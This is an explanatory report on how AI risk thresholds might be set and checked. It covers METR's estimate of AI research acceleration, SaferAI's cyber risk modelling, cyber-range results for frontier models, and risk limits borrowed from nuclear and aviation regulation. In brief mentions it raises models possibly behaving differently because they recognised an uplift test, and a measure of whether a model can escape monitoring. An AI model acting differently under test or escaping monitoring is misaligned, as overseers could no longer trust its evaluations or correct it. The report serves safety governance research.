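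METR later gained much more access to the company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably caused most of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the interval around the estimate runs from roughly 1.3 to 3. If a law set its limit at a doubling, a company with these results could be on either side of it. The estimate also depends on the scale, since progress on a combined index of benchmarks speeds up or slows down if the index's points change in size.

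Outsiders can't easily check the estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that evidence had been redacted. But a regulator would need the same access as METR to repeat the analysis, and METR reported that even with access, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

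In a separate review that November, METR criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

A good argument for counting expectations is that if AI is speeding up research, a company that waits for proof may have a much more capable model by the time it gets it. But the threshold then depends on the company's own forecast. Another company could look at the same data, expect slower progress and truthfully report that it was below the line. Anthropic's announcement went against its apparent interest and came shortly before it sold shares to the public, and American securities law makes companies liable for misleading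 statements in filings for such sales. In other cases, a regulator can't count on a company speaking against its interest or facing that liability.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests reporting measures that outsiders could follow more easily: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Kaplan would base limits on several measures together, including whether a finished model can escape monitoring. This would make gaming harder, but someone would still have to decide what happens when the measures conflict.

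### Tests as evidence, and thresholds tied to risk

The Opus 4.6 review is also a good argument for capability tests. METR found the staff survey unpersuasive, but its own tests helped it reach a conclusion. Testers can examine a model before its release and run the same tests on the next one. They don't have to guess how many criminals will attack hospitals or how quickly the hospitals will repair their software. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds to make decisions, and use risk estimates to help set those thresholds.

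This defence works best while models still fail the tests. Success is much harder to interpret, because it shows that one obstacle has gone but not how many remain. To handle such uncertainty, Kasirzadeh proposes a larger safety buffer, so that developers apply the stricter safeguards even when the estimated risk is somewhat below the threshold. This protects the public but delays some harmless models.

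The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on their safety practices, goes further in its 2026 AI Safety Index and calls for quantitative thresholds tied to risk. For example, a company might replace "significantly help" with a rule that a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. No capability test can show by itself whether a model meets that limit, but a company could work out what test result the limit implies, perhaps that novices with the model succeed no more than twice as often as novices without it. The company would derive that factor of two from stated assumptions about attackers and their chances of success, and a regulator could challenge each one.

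## Can the expected harm from an AI model be calculated?

To work out what test result a risk limit implies, a company needs a model of how an attack leads to harm. Nuclear engineers have built similar models of reactor accidents since the 1970s, and a few research groups are now trying to do the same for AI.

### The reactor study of 1975

American regulators once argued that even the worst reactor accident would have almost no consequences, because physical barriers would contain the radiation. In 1966, experts recognised that a molten core in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such accidents were possible but very unlikely, which required probabilities.

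The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic attempt to calculate the risk of nuclear reactor accidents, WASH-1400, in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study. His team used probabilistic risk assessment, which means breaking accidents into steps, estimating the probability of each and combining the probabilities.

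The method relies on two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault and branches wherever a safety system either works or fails. In an invented example, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling fails 1 time in 10,000 and the containment building fails 1 time in 10. The chance of a radioactive release is then 1 in 100 million per year.

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. Suppose the cooling system fails when both of its pumps fail, and each pump fails 1 time in 100. Both fail 1 time in 10,000, but only if the failures are independent. If the pumps share a power supply that fails 1 time in 1,000, the cooling system is about 11 times more likely to fail, and so a release is about 11 times more likely too.

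Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. At the outset, one technical adviser had asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" A committee that reviewed the study for the Commission reported in 1978 that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty. The committee could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979, the Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary, which critics had found misleadingly reassuring.

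Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on. The accident was good evidence that the team had ranked the causes roughly correctly, though one accident can't confirm a probability of 1 in 20,000. Probabilistic risk assessment later became the basis of American nuclear regulation, including its numerical safety targets.

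### Multiplying three uncertain numbers

For cyberattacks, the natural starting point is the formula for expected harm. Suppose criminals make 1,000 ransomware attempts a year against small companies, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000:

1,000 × 2% × $500,000 = $10 million a year

With help from a new AI model, they make 1,500 attempts and 4% succeed:

1,500 × 4% × $500,000 = $30 million a year

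The added harm is $20 million a year. The extra attempts alone would have added $5 million, and the better success rate alone would have added $10 million. The other $5 million comes from the extra attempts also succeeding at the better rate.

Now suppose the analysts are unsure of each factor by a factor of three. That is, they are 90% confident that the true value is between a third of their estimate and three times their estimate. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, they partly cancel out, and the uncertainty in the product is:

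e^(√3 × ln 3) ≈ 6.7

The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of about seven, so the $30 million estimate could be anything from $4.5 million to $200 million. If the analysts make the same mistake about all three factors, perhaps because they rely on one exaggerated source, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27.

The ratio of harm with the AI model to harm without it can be more reliable than either total. In this example, the model triples the harm, and that ratio depends only on the changes in attempts and success rate. If the true damage per attack is $1.5 million instead of $500,000, the harm still triples, but the added harm is $60 million instead of $20 million. That difference matters if the legal limit is in dollars.

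### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has developed the most detailed method of this kind for AI. Murray and colleagues describe its six steps in their methodology paper. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

The first step is to choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method gives 560 possibilities. SaferAI cut these to nine with the help of four cybersecurity experts, favouring attacks that were already common and that AI seemed likely to help. In the simplest, an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 alters the bank details on a company's invoices. The most advanced is espionage by a leading state agency. Two pairs of scenarios differ only in the size of the target, to show whether AI lets the same attackers attack larger targets.

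In the second step, the researchers break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. To calculate the chance of success, they split an attack into stages, such as getting into a network, gaining administrator rights and moving to other computers, based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attack tactics. An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the researchers multiply the stages' probabilities, each of which assumes success at the stage before.

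The third step is to estimate the harm without AI, which involves a lot of guesswork in the scenario about ransomware at small companies. The attackers are groups of about ten people who both encrypt a victim's files and threaten to publish stolen copies. To estimate the number of groups, the researchers start with about 700 affiliates of ransomware services and assume that 200 are groups of the right size. They assume that 40% of those groups attack small companies, that 40% of those use both forms of extortion, and that 29% of those break in through a software vulnerability. This leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of one to 40.

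The second 40% is especially doubtful. The researchers found several sources reporting that criminals steal data in 83% to 96% of ransomware attacks, but chose a lower figure because it matched their question most directly. Using 80% instead would double the number of groups.

Each group makes about 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500. Anterola and colleagues reproduce the probabilities of success for the individual stages, which mostly run from 50% to 90% and multiply to 8.4%. About 11 out of 12 attempts therefore fail, even though no single stage looks very difficult. At an 8.4% success rate, ten groups making 200 attempts each would carry out about 170 successful attacks a year.

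An outside expert reviews each baseline. To test whether such reviews work, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. That is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and spotting a planted error is easier than knowing the right value.

In the fourth step, the researchers choose key risk indicators, which are measurements, such as benchmark scores, that they can use to update the estimates. They considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose Cybench, which consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which consists of 40 real software vulnerabilities. At the time of the study, the best AI systems solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. Neither benchmark tests how well a model can trick an employee into opening an email, although several of the scenarios depend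 on that. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues put the top Cybench score at about 93% and excluded the benchmark as saturated.

The fifth step is expert elicitation. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated what each factor would be if attackers had a hypothetical AI model that could solve every benchmark task up to a given difficulty. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to make 50 estimates, discuss them with the group and then make them again.

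This process cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The money is trivial for an AI company, but people who understand both AI and cybercrime are scarce. The experts also found the task difficult. One gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

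The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, multiplies the values and repeats the process many times. For quantities without a natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, the researchers use a distribution whose mean is:

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the lowest value is 2, the most likely is 10 and the highest is 48, the mean is 15. A few large values therefore raise the expected harm well above the harm calculated from the most likely values.

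The simulation measures how unsure the experts are about the average yearly damage, not how much the damage varies from year to year, so its output isn't an exceedance curve. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that costs $100 billion. The average damage is $1 billion a year, but in 99 years out of 100 there is none. If the experts agreed on that average, the simulation would produce a narrow range around $1 billion, which a regulator could mistake for a forecast of next year's losses. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risks with rare, extreme outcomes, which is a serious gap for catastrophic risk, and they recommend modelling those risks separately.

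### Using Claude in place of the experts

SaferAI had no human panel for the other eight scenarios. The researchers instead prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five specialists, such as a malware engineer and an intelligence analyst. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The researchers compared Claude's estimates with the human experts' for the same ransomware scenario. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, and never more than 15% away. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the researchers combined all the factors, the increase in risk could be more than ten times larger with the human estimates than with Claude's. Claude's five specialists also disagreed less than the nine people did, possibly because they were all the same AI model.

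The comparison shows that using different estimators can change the answer by more than the sevenfold uncertainty in the invented example. Nobody knows the true values, so the comparison can't establish who was right.

Murray and colleagues present their cyber results mainly as multiples of the harm without AI. The best AI of late 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in the invoice fraud scenario. An AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks would raise the harm further. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

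In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware at large companies, the estimated harm fell. Claude's explanations suggested that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But the fall may be partly an artefact of Claude's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. Removing a long upper tail lowers the mean even if the most likely value stays the same.

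Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Like WASH-1400, their work may be more useful for finding weak points. In the scenario with human experts, attackers without AI had more difficulty gaining administrator rights than moving between computers. With the AI of late 2025, moving between computers became the bigger obstacle. A company that trusted this result might spend more on separating the parts of its network.

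### From test scores to dollars

Anterola and colleagues use a similar calculation to compare the safety thresholds of different AI companies. They estimate the expected harm from each type of attack *j* with and without AI, then add up the differences:

added harm = Σⱼ (harm from *j* with AI − harm from *j* without AI)

They multiply this by an exposure factor *s* that depends on how the developer releases the model. A model that anyone can use through the developer's servers has a factor of 1. They double it for a model with downloadable weights. For more restricted access, they calculate it as:

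*s* = access × capability retained × speed × failure to detect + leakage

The first four terms represent how many attackers get in, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can work and how often the developer misses them. Leakage covers other routes, such as theft of the model.

They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, but many victims never report. Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack, from simple phishing to national sabotage, and estimate what Anthropic's Mythos Preview model would add:

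| How the developer releases the model | Added harm per year | If cybercrime costs $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Open to the public on its servers | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| The same, with stronger safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
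| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The ranges reflect only the uncertainty about the cost of cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues describe all the other inputs as "author-calibrated priors", meaning their own starting guesses. They chose the figures for the ten types of attack so that the total would be $500 billion, and they cite no source for the exposure factors. They also left out the simulation step that SaferAI uses to combine uncertainties.

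The $67.9 billion estimate is based on the assumption that AI leads to extra attempts but doesn't help attackers who were already active. For ransomware at large companies, the baseline is 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each. AI adds 5,000 attempts with a 60% success rate, causing $12 billion in added harm. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing attempts from 50% to 60%, it would add another $20 billion. But the estimate also leaves out any benefit AI brings to defenders. Anterola and colleagues find that if better defences cancelled 75% of the added harm from the simpler attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

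Most of the total, $49.65 billion, comes from simpler attacks such as phishing and basic malware, and depends little on how advanced the model is. Even if the model could never complete a sophisticated attack by itself, the total would still be about $50 billion. A regulator with a limit of $1 billion a year would therefore reject public access both to models that are weak at hacking and to models that are strong at it.

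Anterola and colleagues take their $1 billion limit from California's law. The comparison is loose because the law applies the limit to a single incident, while their total adds up millions of small crimes over a year. A developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level with public access to get below $1 billion. To study whether vetting customers achieves this, auditors could measure how often criminals get through the checks.

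### A floor based on a simulated attack

For their proposed cyber threshold, Anterola and colleagues rely on a test instead. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a cyber range, a simulated company network that an AI agent tries to take over. A complete attack takes 32 steps. These are the results they compiled:

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
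| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The models had a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, except GPT-4o, which had 10 million. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

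The lowest proposed threshold is the first complete attack. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed attacks at a rate distinguishable from zero, in tests with the budget, software and number of attempts fixed in advance. Higher thresholds would cover models that find new vulnerabilities by themselves and models that break into well-defended networks.

Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero, to keep a single lucky run from determining the result. The rule doesn't prevent this, because the lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success. For one success in ten runs, it is about 0.25%. A regulator who wanted to guard against flukes would have to require at least two successes or set the minimum rate above zero.

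A test with only ten attempts can also easily miss a capability. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 11% chance of failing all ten, and one that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance.

A shared minimum standard would have treated two similar models alike. In April 2026, OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the cyber range that month, but Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold.

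As Anterola and colleagues say, the floor would still apply if the dollar estimates changed. It is therefore a capability threshold, with the same advantages and problems as others. The range shows whether a model can take over one simulated network, but real networks differ. When Anterola and colleagues multiplied the probabilities from SaferAI's ransomware scenario, they got a success rate of 8.4%. The range gave 60% for what they treat as the same quantity. They leave this sevenfold gap as an open question.

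### Too little evidence for a biological floor

Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach on biological weapons and concluded that they could not set a floor. Analysts can check at least some of their guesses about cybercrime against records of attacks, but there have been almost no attempts at sophisticated biological attacks, nobody has measured the chance of completing the whole process, and the number of casualties is hypothetical.

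One proposed method divides an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiplies the probabilities of success at each stage. AI helps most with the stages that depend on information, but some of the others depend on materials, equipment and practical skill. If AI raised the chance of success in planning from 50% to 100%, the overall chance would only double, however well the model did in planning tests.

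The difficult stages may offer less protection than this suggests. An attacker may have several routes through a stage, and an estimate that considers only one will understate the risk. AI-designed molecules and automated laboratories may also make the physical stages easier, so Anterola and colleagues treat the protection from those stages as temporary.

They also found no biological test that covers the whole process, is still difficult for the best models and has been independently validated. The closest are Anthropic's uplift trials. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and the figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just short of the twofold increase Anthropic was watching for. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful. These trials were small and the figures have no confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise. The models may also have behaved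 differently because they recognised the test.

Anterola and colleagues instead describe a future floor. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, and the floor would apply if a simulation showed a large enough increase, perhaps twofold, driven by the physical and practical stages. Experts have not yet made the estimates for those stages.

### A speed limit for AI research

For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues don't calculate harm at all, because there is no specific route from faster research to a catastrophe. They measure the pace of progress using the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. If a company's new model scores *C*ₙ at time *t*ₙ and an earlier one scored *C*ₖ at time *t*ₖ, the rate of progress is:

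*r* = (*C*ₙ − *C*ₖ) / (*t*ₙ − *t*ₖ)

A company crosses the threshold if this rate is at least five times its past trend over at least three months. The figure of five comes from OpenAI's framework. Anthropic's framework uses twice the past trend over a year, which amounts to the same extra progress. Five times the normal pace for a quarter of a year adds (5 − 1) × ¼ = 1 year of progress, and twice the normal pace for a year adds (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 year.

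Mythos Preview scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 about four and a half months earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, 2.66 times the rate of 16.4 between two earlier Claude models. At that ratio, Anthropic had not crossed the proposed threshold.

Outsiders can repeat this calculation if the scores are public, which is a big advantage over METR's later assessment of Anthropic, where most of the best evidence was confidential. But the result doesn't show why progress sped up, and a company might just have bought more computers. The test is also backward-looking, because a new model's score reflects research done before that model could help. Anterola and colleagues accept this because they want a minimum that every company could agree to.

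### A workbook with broader categories

A 2025 workbook by Wisakanto and co-authors adapts probabilistic risk assessment to AI. Assessors look for as many hazards as they can find by going through the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use. They then trace how each hazard could lead to harm. SaferAI instead starts with a few attacks and studies them in detail. According to Murray and colleagues, the workbook's approach is systematic but can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

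The workbook also asks for less precision. Assessors choose from broad bands of likelihood and severity, each of which can span a factor of ten or more, and place each scenario on a ten-level scale. They can estimate likelihood from three parts:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Broad bands more accurately reflect what assessors know, and a small team can fill them in without recruiting a panel for every factor. But they can hide real changes. In the earlier example, the harm rose from $10 million to $30 million a year, but both figures would fit in a band from $10 million to $100 million. The workbook is therefore better suited to finding dangers that a company has overlooked than to measuring how much risk a new model adds.

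### Should experts estimate the total directly?

One critic of SaferAI's approach argued in 2026 that experts would do better to examine a new AI model and estimate the total damage directly. An expert estimating the total can allow for anything that seems important, while one estimating the chance of a single stage, given a benchmark score, can't correct the risk model if it leaves something out.

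SaferAI's risk models leave out how attackers and defenders adapt to each other. In the worked example, AI doubled the success rate to 4%, and 1,500 attempts caused $30 million of harm a year. If the higher profits attracted enough criminals to double the attempts, the harm would be $60 million a year. If companies instead improved their security and the success rate fell to 2.5%, it would be about $19 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. They also assume a zero probability of success for any route they haven't included.

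SaferAI's researchers replied that the experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to think about. They also cited a standard textbook on elicitation, which refers to three studies from 1988 to 1996 that support breaking a question into parts. Experts who estimate a total may each be imagining a different attack, so it is hard to tell what they disagree about. Defenders also can't tell from a total which stage of an attack to block.

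The critic was not persuaded by the point about agreement. If experts agree about every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree with how SaferAI combines the parts. Asking the narrow questions would then hide that disagreement in a formula the organisers chose.

This objection is strong when the aim is to estimate the size of the risk. The studies that SaferAI cited are old and did not involve AI, and its researchers conceded that errors in combining the estimates might cancel the benefit of asking narrower questions. The detailed risk model is more useful for deciding where to spend money on defence, or for letting outsiders challenge a particular assumption. SaferAI hopes to use both methods in future and compare the results. A large gap would at least show that something was missing.

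### What validation would require

Researchers could test these methods by publishing forecasts and comparing them with what happens. Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If consistent yearly figures showed no increase, that would be strong evidence against the risk model.

Most predictions are harder to check. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to Mythos Preview would cause $67.9 billion in cybercrime losses. That would raise the world total by about 14%, but nobody could detect such a rise when estimates of the total range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even if they could, investigators would have to work out how much of the increase was due to AI, and to which model.

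Narrower predictions are more promising. Insurers and security companies could count ransomware attacks on small companies and compare the number with SaferAI's forecast. They would need to record failed attempts as well as successes. Murray and colleagues say this is rare, because attackers mostly reveal only their successes and victims often hide attacks or never notice them. Insurers and security companies would also need to record which defences each company had and whether the attackers used AI. Without these records, a forecast that overestimated the number of attempts and underestimated their success rate could look right by accident.

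A fair test would also compare competing methods. Researchers could ask one panel to estimate the separate factors, ask another to estimate only the total, and extend the recent trend as a third forecast. If the detailed risk model did no better than the trend, regulators would have little reason to pay for it. Repeating the estimates with a new panel and the same evidence would show whether the results are consistent.

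None of this would work for catastrophes that have never happened. Jackson and colleagues describe a proposal to use probabilities for most risks and to require firm guarantees against events that are categorically unacceptable. Developers can't yet offer such guarantees for a general-purpose model because people keep finding ways around its safeguards.

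## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides?

Suppose analysts agreed that releasing a new model would add 1 in a million to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. A regulator would still have to decide whether to allow the release. That decision depends partly on value judgments, such as how much the model's benefits matter, who should bear the danger, and how much worse one large disaster is than many small ones. Two regulators who agree on every fact can therefore reach different decisions.

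### What a risk threshold has to settle

Koessler and colleagues point out that someone has to decide what a risk threshold covers before choosing its level. A limit on harm within 12 months would fit a company's yearly planning, but it would miss the harm if a terrorist group used an AI model to start a three-year weapons project. The threshold also has to specify where harm counts. American nuclear regulators consider people who live near a plant, but criminals can use an AI model against a target anywhere.

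The acceptable level of risk depends on how the regulator weighs harms against benefits. Shipping regulators have tried to do this by calculating the ratio of aviation's risk of death to its economic benefits, which they estimated from company revenue, and applying the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue leaves out many benefits to society, such as scientific discoveries.

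The regulator must also decide how much weight to give the cost of safety. Many industries use two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. In the British nuclear industry, the lower limit is a 1-in-a-million yearly risk of death, and the upper limit is 100 times higher.

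The regulator must decide how large a margin to leave for errors in the risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues favour a larger margin when the harm is irreversible.

Because risk estimates are so unreliable, the paper recommends against using a risk threshold alone to decide whether to release a model, or even to set a capability threshold. If a model exceeded the risk threshold, the company might have to run more tests, or notify its board or a regulator with the power to veto the release. But a company could keep a capability threshold that its estimates suggest is too lax, if it had good reasons to distrust those estimates. This exception is risky because a company that wants to release a model can usually find reasons to distrust an estimate. It could then decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, and one of the paper's main arguments for risk thresholds is that they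 prevent this.

### Nuclear safety goals

American nuclear regulators took decades to answer the same question. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress required "adequate protection" of the public but left the regulator to work out what that meant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes how regulators spent two decades making cautious assumptions about severe accidents and requiring designs that could cope with them, without stating how much risk remained. In 1980, after the WASH-1400 reactor safety study and the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC's advisory committee proposed numerical limits.

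The committee's report called setting these limits a "predominantly social and political" task. As one comparison, it estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. It therefore proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and ideally fewer than two.

The NRC adopted its final policy in 1986, after a two-year trial. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For example, if other accidents kill 1 person in 2,000 each year, the limit is 1 in 2 million. A similar 0.1% limit applies to cancer deaths within ten miles.

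Nobody can observe a risk of 1 in 2 million directly, so the staff wanted a limit on an earlier stage of the accident. In 1990, the commissioners endorsed a benchmark for core damage of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per reactor per year. The staff also spent several years trying to define a "large release" of radiation, which was supposed to happen less than once in a million years per reactor. They gave up in 1993 after finding that any definition would make this limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was meant to represent.

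Officials use these numbers to judge whether the regulations are strict enough, but an operator gets a licence by complying with the regulations. The NRC said the safety goal policy "was not a regulation", although it influenced the agency's decisions. In 1990, the commissioners told staff not to use the numerical objectives as licensing requirements, because the results of risk assessments were still too uncertain. They also told staff to treat the goals as defining "how safe is safe enough", although the NRC (1998) noted that the policy statement doesn't include this guidance.

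The NRC also uses the core-damage benchmark to help decide when to require safety upgrades beyond adequate protection. Such an upgrade must increase safety substantially and be worth its cost. The NRC regards the increase in safety as clearly substantial if the upgrade would cut the yearly chance of core damage by 1 in 10,000 or more.

Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI, in which risk goals shape the rules and the rules decide individual cases. Core damage plays a similar role to a capability threshold because it comes earlier in the chain of events than deaths and is easier to estimate. But nuclear engineers could calculate how a damaged core might lead to deaths among the plant's neighbours, while AI researchers have no comparably reliable way to estimate deaths from a test score.

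### Once in a billion flight-hours

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours follows from a broader target. All of an aircraft's systems together should cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, the limit for each is:

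10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The figure of 100 matters because, if there were really 1,000 such conditions, an aircraft could meet the limit for every one and still have an accident every million hours. Engineers can at least list an aircraft's systems and consider how each might fail, but nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose AI model.

The billion-hour figure comes from guidance, now set out in the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The guidance does not have "the force and effect of law", and a manufacturer may propose another way to show that its aircraft is safe. A binding regulation, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood that two faults will combine to cause a catastrophe when either could go unnoticed for more than one flight. The FAA introduced this rule partly because hidden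 faults had contributed to accidents and other incidents, whereas AI regulators have no catastrophes to learn from.

The FAA doesn't always ask for a probability. It exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from the general safety assessment because so many factors can lead to an evacuation that nobody can work out the probability of each scenario. Instead, it requires specific design features or demonstrations of reliability. This shows that even a regulator with plenty of data and long experience of calculating risks may decide that estimating a probability isn't worthwhile for some dangers.

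### Lower limits for larger disasters

Dutch nuclear plants face the same limits as other Dutch industrial sites, and the tolerated probability falls faster than the number of deaths rises. Koessler and colleagues give the nuclear formula as 10⁻⁵/N² per year for an accident that kills 10 × N people, which is equivalent to the limit for other sites. The limit is 1 in 100,000 per year for ten deaths and 1 in a billion per year for 1,000.

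The model at the start of this section, with its 1-in-a-million chance of killing 1,000 people, would exceed the Dutch limit by a factor of 1,000, and a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels by the same factor. But British regulators have treated the same probability of 1,000 deaths as acceptable for transporting dangerous substances. The comparison is rough, because these limits apply to physical sites and transport within one country, while people all over the world may use the model. Still, regulators in these industries disagree by several orders of magnitude about how much risk is acceptable, even though they have much better data than AI regulators do.

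The American committee proposed a milder adjustment in 1980. It raised the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths. The NRC's final goals have no such weighting. They limit the risk to each individual, which is the same whether a hundred or a million people live near the plant.

Limits on individual risk work badly for AI because the potential victims are so spread out. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million per year. If AI-assisted attacks killed 1,000 people every year, at random among the world's 8 billion, each person's risk would be only 1 in 8 million, well within the limit. A useful threshold for AI would therefore have to cover total deaths.

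### Fixed requirements alongside probabilities

Safety regulators rarely rely on probabilities alone. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and finds that all five combine probability estimates with fixed tests that don't depend on how likely the event is.

A nuclear operator must show that emergency cooling would protect the core after a major pipe break, even if another safety system failed at the same time. An aircraft must be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. Banks estimate the probability of large losses, but regulators also make them show that they could survive a specified severe recession. The US Navy's submarine safety programme goes further and excludes probability estimates from certification, because inspectors can't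 verify them. Engineers do use such estimates selectively for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries.

Cybersecurity is the weakest example. Companies often rank software vulnerabilities with a severity score that largely ignores how likely anyone is to exploit them. The method is fixed, but it doesn't guarantee that a system will withstand an attack.

Touzet and colleagues suggest a similar combination for AI. In one version, developers would estimate the risk from a model, independent experts would audit the estimates, and regulators would compare them with limits society had set in advance. For harms so severe that their probability "*must* be zero", they call for proof that the harms can't happen. This is a stricter standard than the other industries use. A reactor that passes the pipe-break test can survive that accident under the stated assumptions, but it might still melt down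 for another reason.

Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers can't provide such proof today. Engineers design a reactor from parts they understand, while a developer trains a model on data and only partly understands how it works inside. No one can safely test a real loss of control, either. The paper therefore calls for more research into AI systems whose safety can be proved. Until that research succeeds, a regulator who insisted on proof would have to ban frontier models. Most of the paper's authors work at SaferAI, which develops the kind of risk modelling they recommend, but their account of what other industries do doesn't depend on that affiliation.

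### Thresholds that are "good, not perfect"

In the meantime, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. Developers and regulators would act when a model substantially increases a risk, before the increase becomes severe. For a model with downloadable weights, the researchers suggest a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert, because people can remove its safeguards.

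Their recommendations cover eight kinds of risk, including some that most companies' safety frameworks leave out. A model would cross the threshold for biological and similar weapons if it were substantially more useful to an attacker than scientific literature, technical manuals and internet archives. It would cross another threshold if it could displace enough workers to leave large groups destitute, with no measures such as a basic income to protect them.

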